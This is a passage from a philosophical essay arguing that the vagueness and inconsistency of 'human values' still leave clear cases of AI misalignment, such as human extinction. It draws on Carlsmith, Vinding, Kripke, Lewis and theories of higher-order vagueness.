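A being that knew everything would be nothing like you, which is a problem for the natural idea that your values are those you would have with full information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It tells him that the bouncing light is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't understand its appeal. It also warns him that creating a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has discovered something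 precious or become misguided.

The values a person would have with full information might also depend on how she became informed, such as which books she read first. Asking people which route they endorse doesn't solve the problem, because their present views about it may conflict and their idealised selves will tend to endorse whatever route produced them. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could believe that the brainwashing had shown her what matters.

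If each defensible way of idealising a person gives one sharpening of her values, S could be very wide. Even so, Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he says it would be a mistake for him to spend his resources torturing cats, since none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want that. So although the mirrors and the puppies may both be borderline, the torture is still a clear failure of alignment.

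This reasoning has a gap, because a single admissible self that wanted to eat bricks would make eating bricks borderline, however many others disagreed. One could require only that nearly all the selves agree, much as Yudkowsky's proposal requires strong but not unanimous agreement between people. But the limit on how many selves could dissent would probably be vague too.

Vinding (2018) argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that a person's present preferences leave most future questions open because a brain can't hold enough information to settle them. Our ancestors ten million years ago had no views about colonising space, and we are in much the same position with states of consciousness that nobody has yet experienced. A little new information can also reverse a person's view. Vinding says he changed from a classical to a negative utilitarian after meeting a few arguments that were new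 to him. He concludes that a machine that will do exactly what we would want is "a pipe dream", and that we can hope to give only rough guidance.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to match human values precisely, but a weaker one against identifying clear failures. Vinding notes, for example, that nobody can confidently predict what you will want for dinner in twenty years, when dishes may contain ingredients that don't exist yet. We can still confidently predict that you won't want your dinner to be poisoned.

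### Doubts about meaning in general

Some philosophers have doubted that people's behaviour settles what any of their words mean. W. V. O. Quine held that any language, even one's own, can be translated in indefinitely many equally adequate ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "The same person" might mean "someone with the same body" or "someone with the same memories". Past use fits either meaning, because nobody had ever met a case that fit one but not the other.

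Saul Kripke described a more radical doubt in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum you have done fits both "plus" and "quus". Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant "plus" all along, so that your answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

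One can do the same to "human values". Let "quvalues" agree with human values about every outcome except those in which AI kills everyone, which are hits under "quvalues". AI has never killed everyone, so people's judgements about actual events fit "quvalues" too. If "quvalues" is an admissible sharpening, F1000 isn't a clear miss. But the same construction works on "dead", "tree" and "plus", so it shows nothing special about "human values". Someone who accepts it has no more reason to doubt that F1000 is a miss than to doubt that 68 and 57 make 125.

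David Lewis replied to such doubts that use alone doesn't fix meaning. Some candidate meanings are more natural than others, because they group things that really are alike, and a word means the most natural candidate that fits its use well enough. "Plus" is more natural than "quus". Similarly, a standard that condemns killing is more natural than one that condemns it except when everyone is killed. Lewis thought this applies to desires too, so we should interpret people as wanting a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday.

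If naturalness amounted to simplicity, it wouldn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem on its own, because wanting to be burned is as simple as wanting not to be. But Lewis also held that we should interpret people as broadly reasonable, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

Requiring sharpenings to be natural removes the bizarre ones from S but leaves the ordinary vagueness, since giving welfare a weight of 0.31 is no more natural than giving it a weight of 0.32.

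Quine's doubt is harder to dismiss for cases like the prince and the cobbler. How "human values" applies to copies of minds may be unsettled, because people have never needed to decide whether a copy of someone is that person. It doesn't follow that how the term applies to mass killing is unsettled, since people have had a great deal of practice judging that.

### Values that contradict each other

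Vinding also objects that human values are "sharply, irreconcilably inconsistent" and not merely fuzzy. For example, some people, including Benatar, think the ideal future population is zero, while many classical utilitarians think it is enormous. These views conflict even if both are precise.

Suppose the value target combines both sides' demands, and an outcome hits it only by meeting all of them. No population is both zero and enormous, so every outcome is a miss, F0 as much as F1000, and every AI system that brings one about is misaligned. The sceptic who says that "human values" is too vague to miss wanted the opposite conclusion, that there is no fact about whether any system is misaligned. A contradictory target makes "misaligned" trivially true of every system instead of empty. Developers couldn't use the contradiction to defend their own system, but nobody could use the label to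 choose between systems either.

The test with S doesn't work on a contradictory target. Such a target has no admissible sharpenings, and any claim holds for every member of an empty set, so each outcome would count as both a clear hit and a clear miss.

One can repair the target by ranking violations instead of forbidding them all. An outcome is then a miss if some available alternative violates the demands less badly. Suppose that the patient who asks the hospital's AI assistant whether she is dying has about a year to live. The assistant, which must neither lie to her nor distress her, has three possible replies:

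- The truth will distress her.
- Telling her that she will recover is a lie.
- Telling her that she has a week to live is a lie that will distress her even more than the truth.

The last reply is worse than the truth by both standards, so it is a clear miss whichever order matters more. Choosing between the truth and the comforting lie requires knowing whether lying is worse than causing distress. If the hospital's values don't settle that, each ranking is an admissible sharpening and both replies are borderline, which turns the contradiction into ordinary indeterminacy.

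We can treat the dispute about population the same way. Benatar and the classical utilitarians can agree that letting people decide for themselves whether to have children is better than having an AI kill everyone, though strict negative utilitarians might disagree. Vinding himself thinks the closest we can get to a shared human will is a set of compromise rules between people who strongly disagree. Any such compromise has to treat some violations as worse than others.

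### Whether "clear" is vague too

The limit of 0.4 on the weights was an arbitrary choice. If a weight of 0.4 is admissible, it is hard to see why 0.401 isn't. So S itself seems to have no sharp boundary, and neither does the range of clear misses. This higher-order vagueness gives the sceptic another sorites:

1. F1000 is a clear miss.
2. Undoing one small loss never turns a clear miss into a future that isn't a clear miss.
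3. So F0 is a clear miss.

Line 2 is tolerance again, this time about "clear miss", and the epistemicists' and degree theorists' replies to the original sorites work here too.

Supervaluationists can also sharpen the word "admissible". Suppose the limit on the weights could reasonably be anything from 0.38 to 0.45. Extinction scores at most 45 even on the loosest limit, so it is clearly a clear miss. If the limit could reasonably be as high as 0.55, it would be unclear whether extinction was a clear miss.

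Graff found a more stubborn version, which she set out in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003). Supervaluationists can explain why nobody sees a boundary in the row by saying that a clear hit is never next to a clear miss. If "clearly" is vague, the same should hold one level up, so that a future that is clearly a clear hit is never next to one that clearly isn't a clear hit, and likewise at every higher level. Supervaluationists who equate truth with truth on every sharpening also accept a rule that lets them infer "clearly P" from "P". Together these lead to a contradiction:

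1. F1000 is a miss, so by the rule it is clearly a miss.
2. F999 is next to it, so F999 isn't a clear hit. By the rule, it clearly isn't one.
3. F998 is next to F999, so F998 isn't clearly a clear hit.
4. Each further step back adds another "clearly", so F0 isn't a hit with a thousand "clearly"s in front.
5. But F0 is a hit, and applying the rule a thousand times gives it a thousand "clearly"s.

One way out is to give up the rule. F0 can then be a clear hit without being clear at a thousand levels, just as F1000 had only nine levels of knowledge in the epistemicist's version of the row.

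Bobzien's (2015) *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness* presents a theory on which clear cases are clearly clear, and so on at every level. A future is borderline if competent judges can't tell whether it is a miss, and then they can't tell whether it is borderline either. So no future is clearly borderline, and there is no endless series of narrower borderline zones between the clear hits and the clear misses. Bobzien shows that the theory's logic is consistent. She thinks the paradoxes of higher-order vagueness arise because philosophers confuse being unable to tell whether a word applies with sorting things into a category labelled "borderline".

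Others leave the boundary of the borderline region vague, or doubt that the problem exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye states his theory of vagueness in a vague language, so he never has to draw an exact line around the borderline cases. One could describe S in the same way, and say that extinction misses on any sharpening that comes close to being admissible. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, calls higher-order vagueness "no basic datum but an illusion", which he blames on misunderstandings of ordinary vagueness. Some who agree point out that people never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid the phrase only because it is confusing, and that it still makes sense.

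If F1000 was well inside the range of clear misses, it remains a clear miss on all of these accounts. Vagueness in "clear" affects the futures near the edge of that range, where an auditor may be unsure whether to call a system misaligned or borderline.

Higher-order vagueness also causes trouble for the sceptic who says that a phrase without a boundary marks no distinction. If "borderline case" has borderline cases, then "vague" is a vague word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Frege could then no longer coherently describe vague words as incoherent, since he would need a vague word to do it. Similarly, if the sceptic were right, "vague" would mark no distinction, and there would be no fact about whether "human values" is vague.
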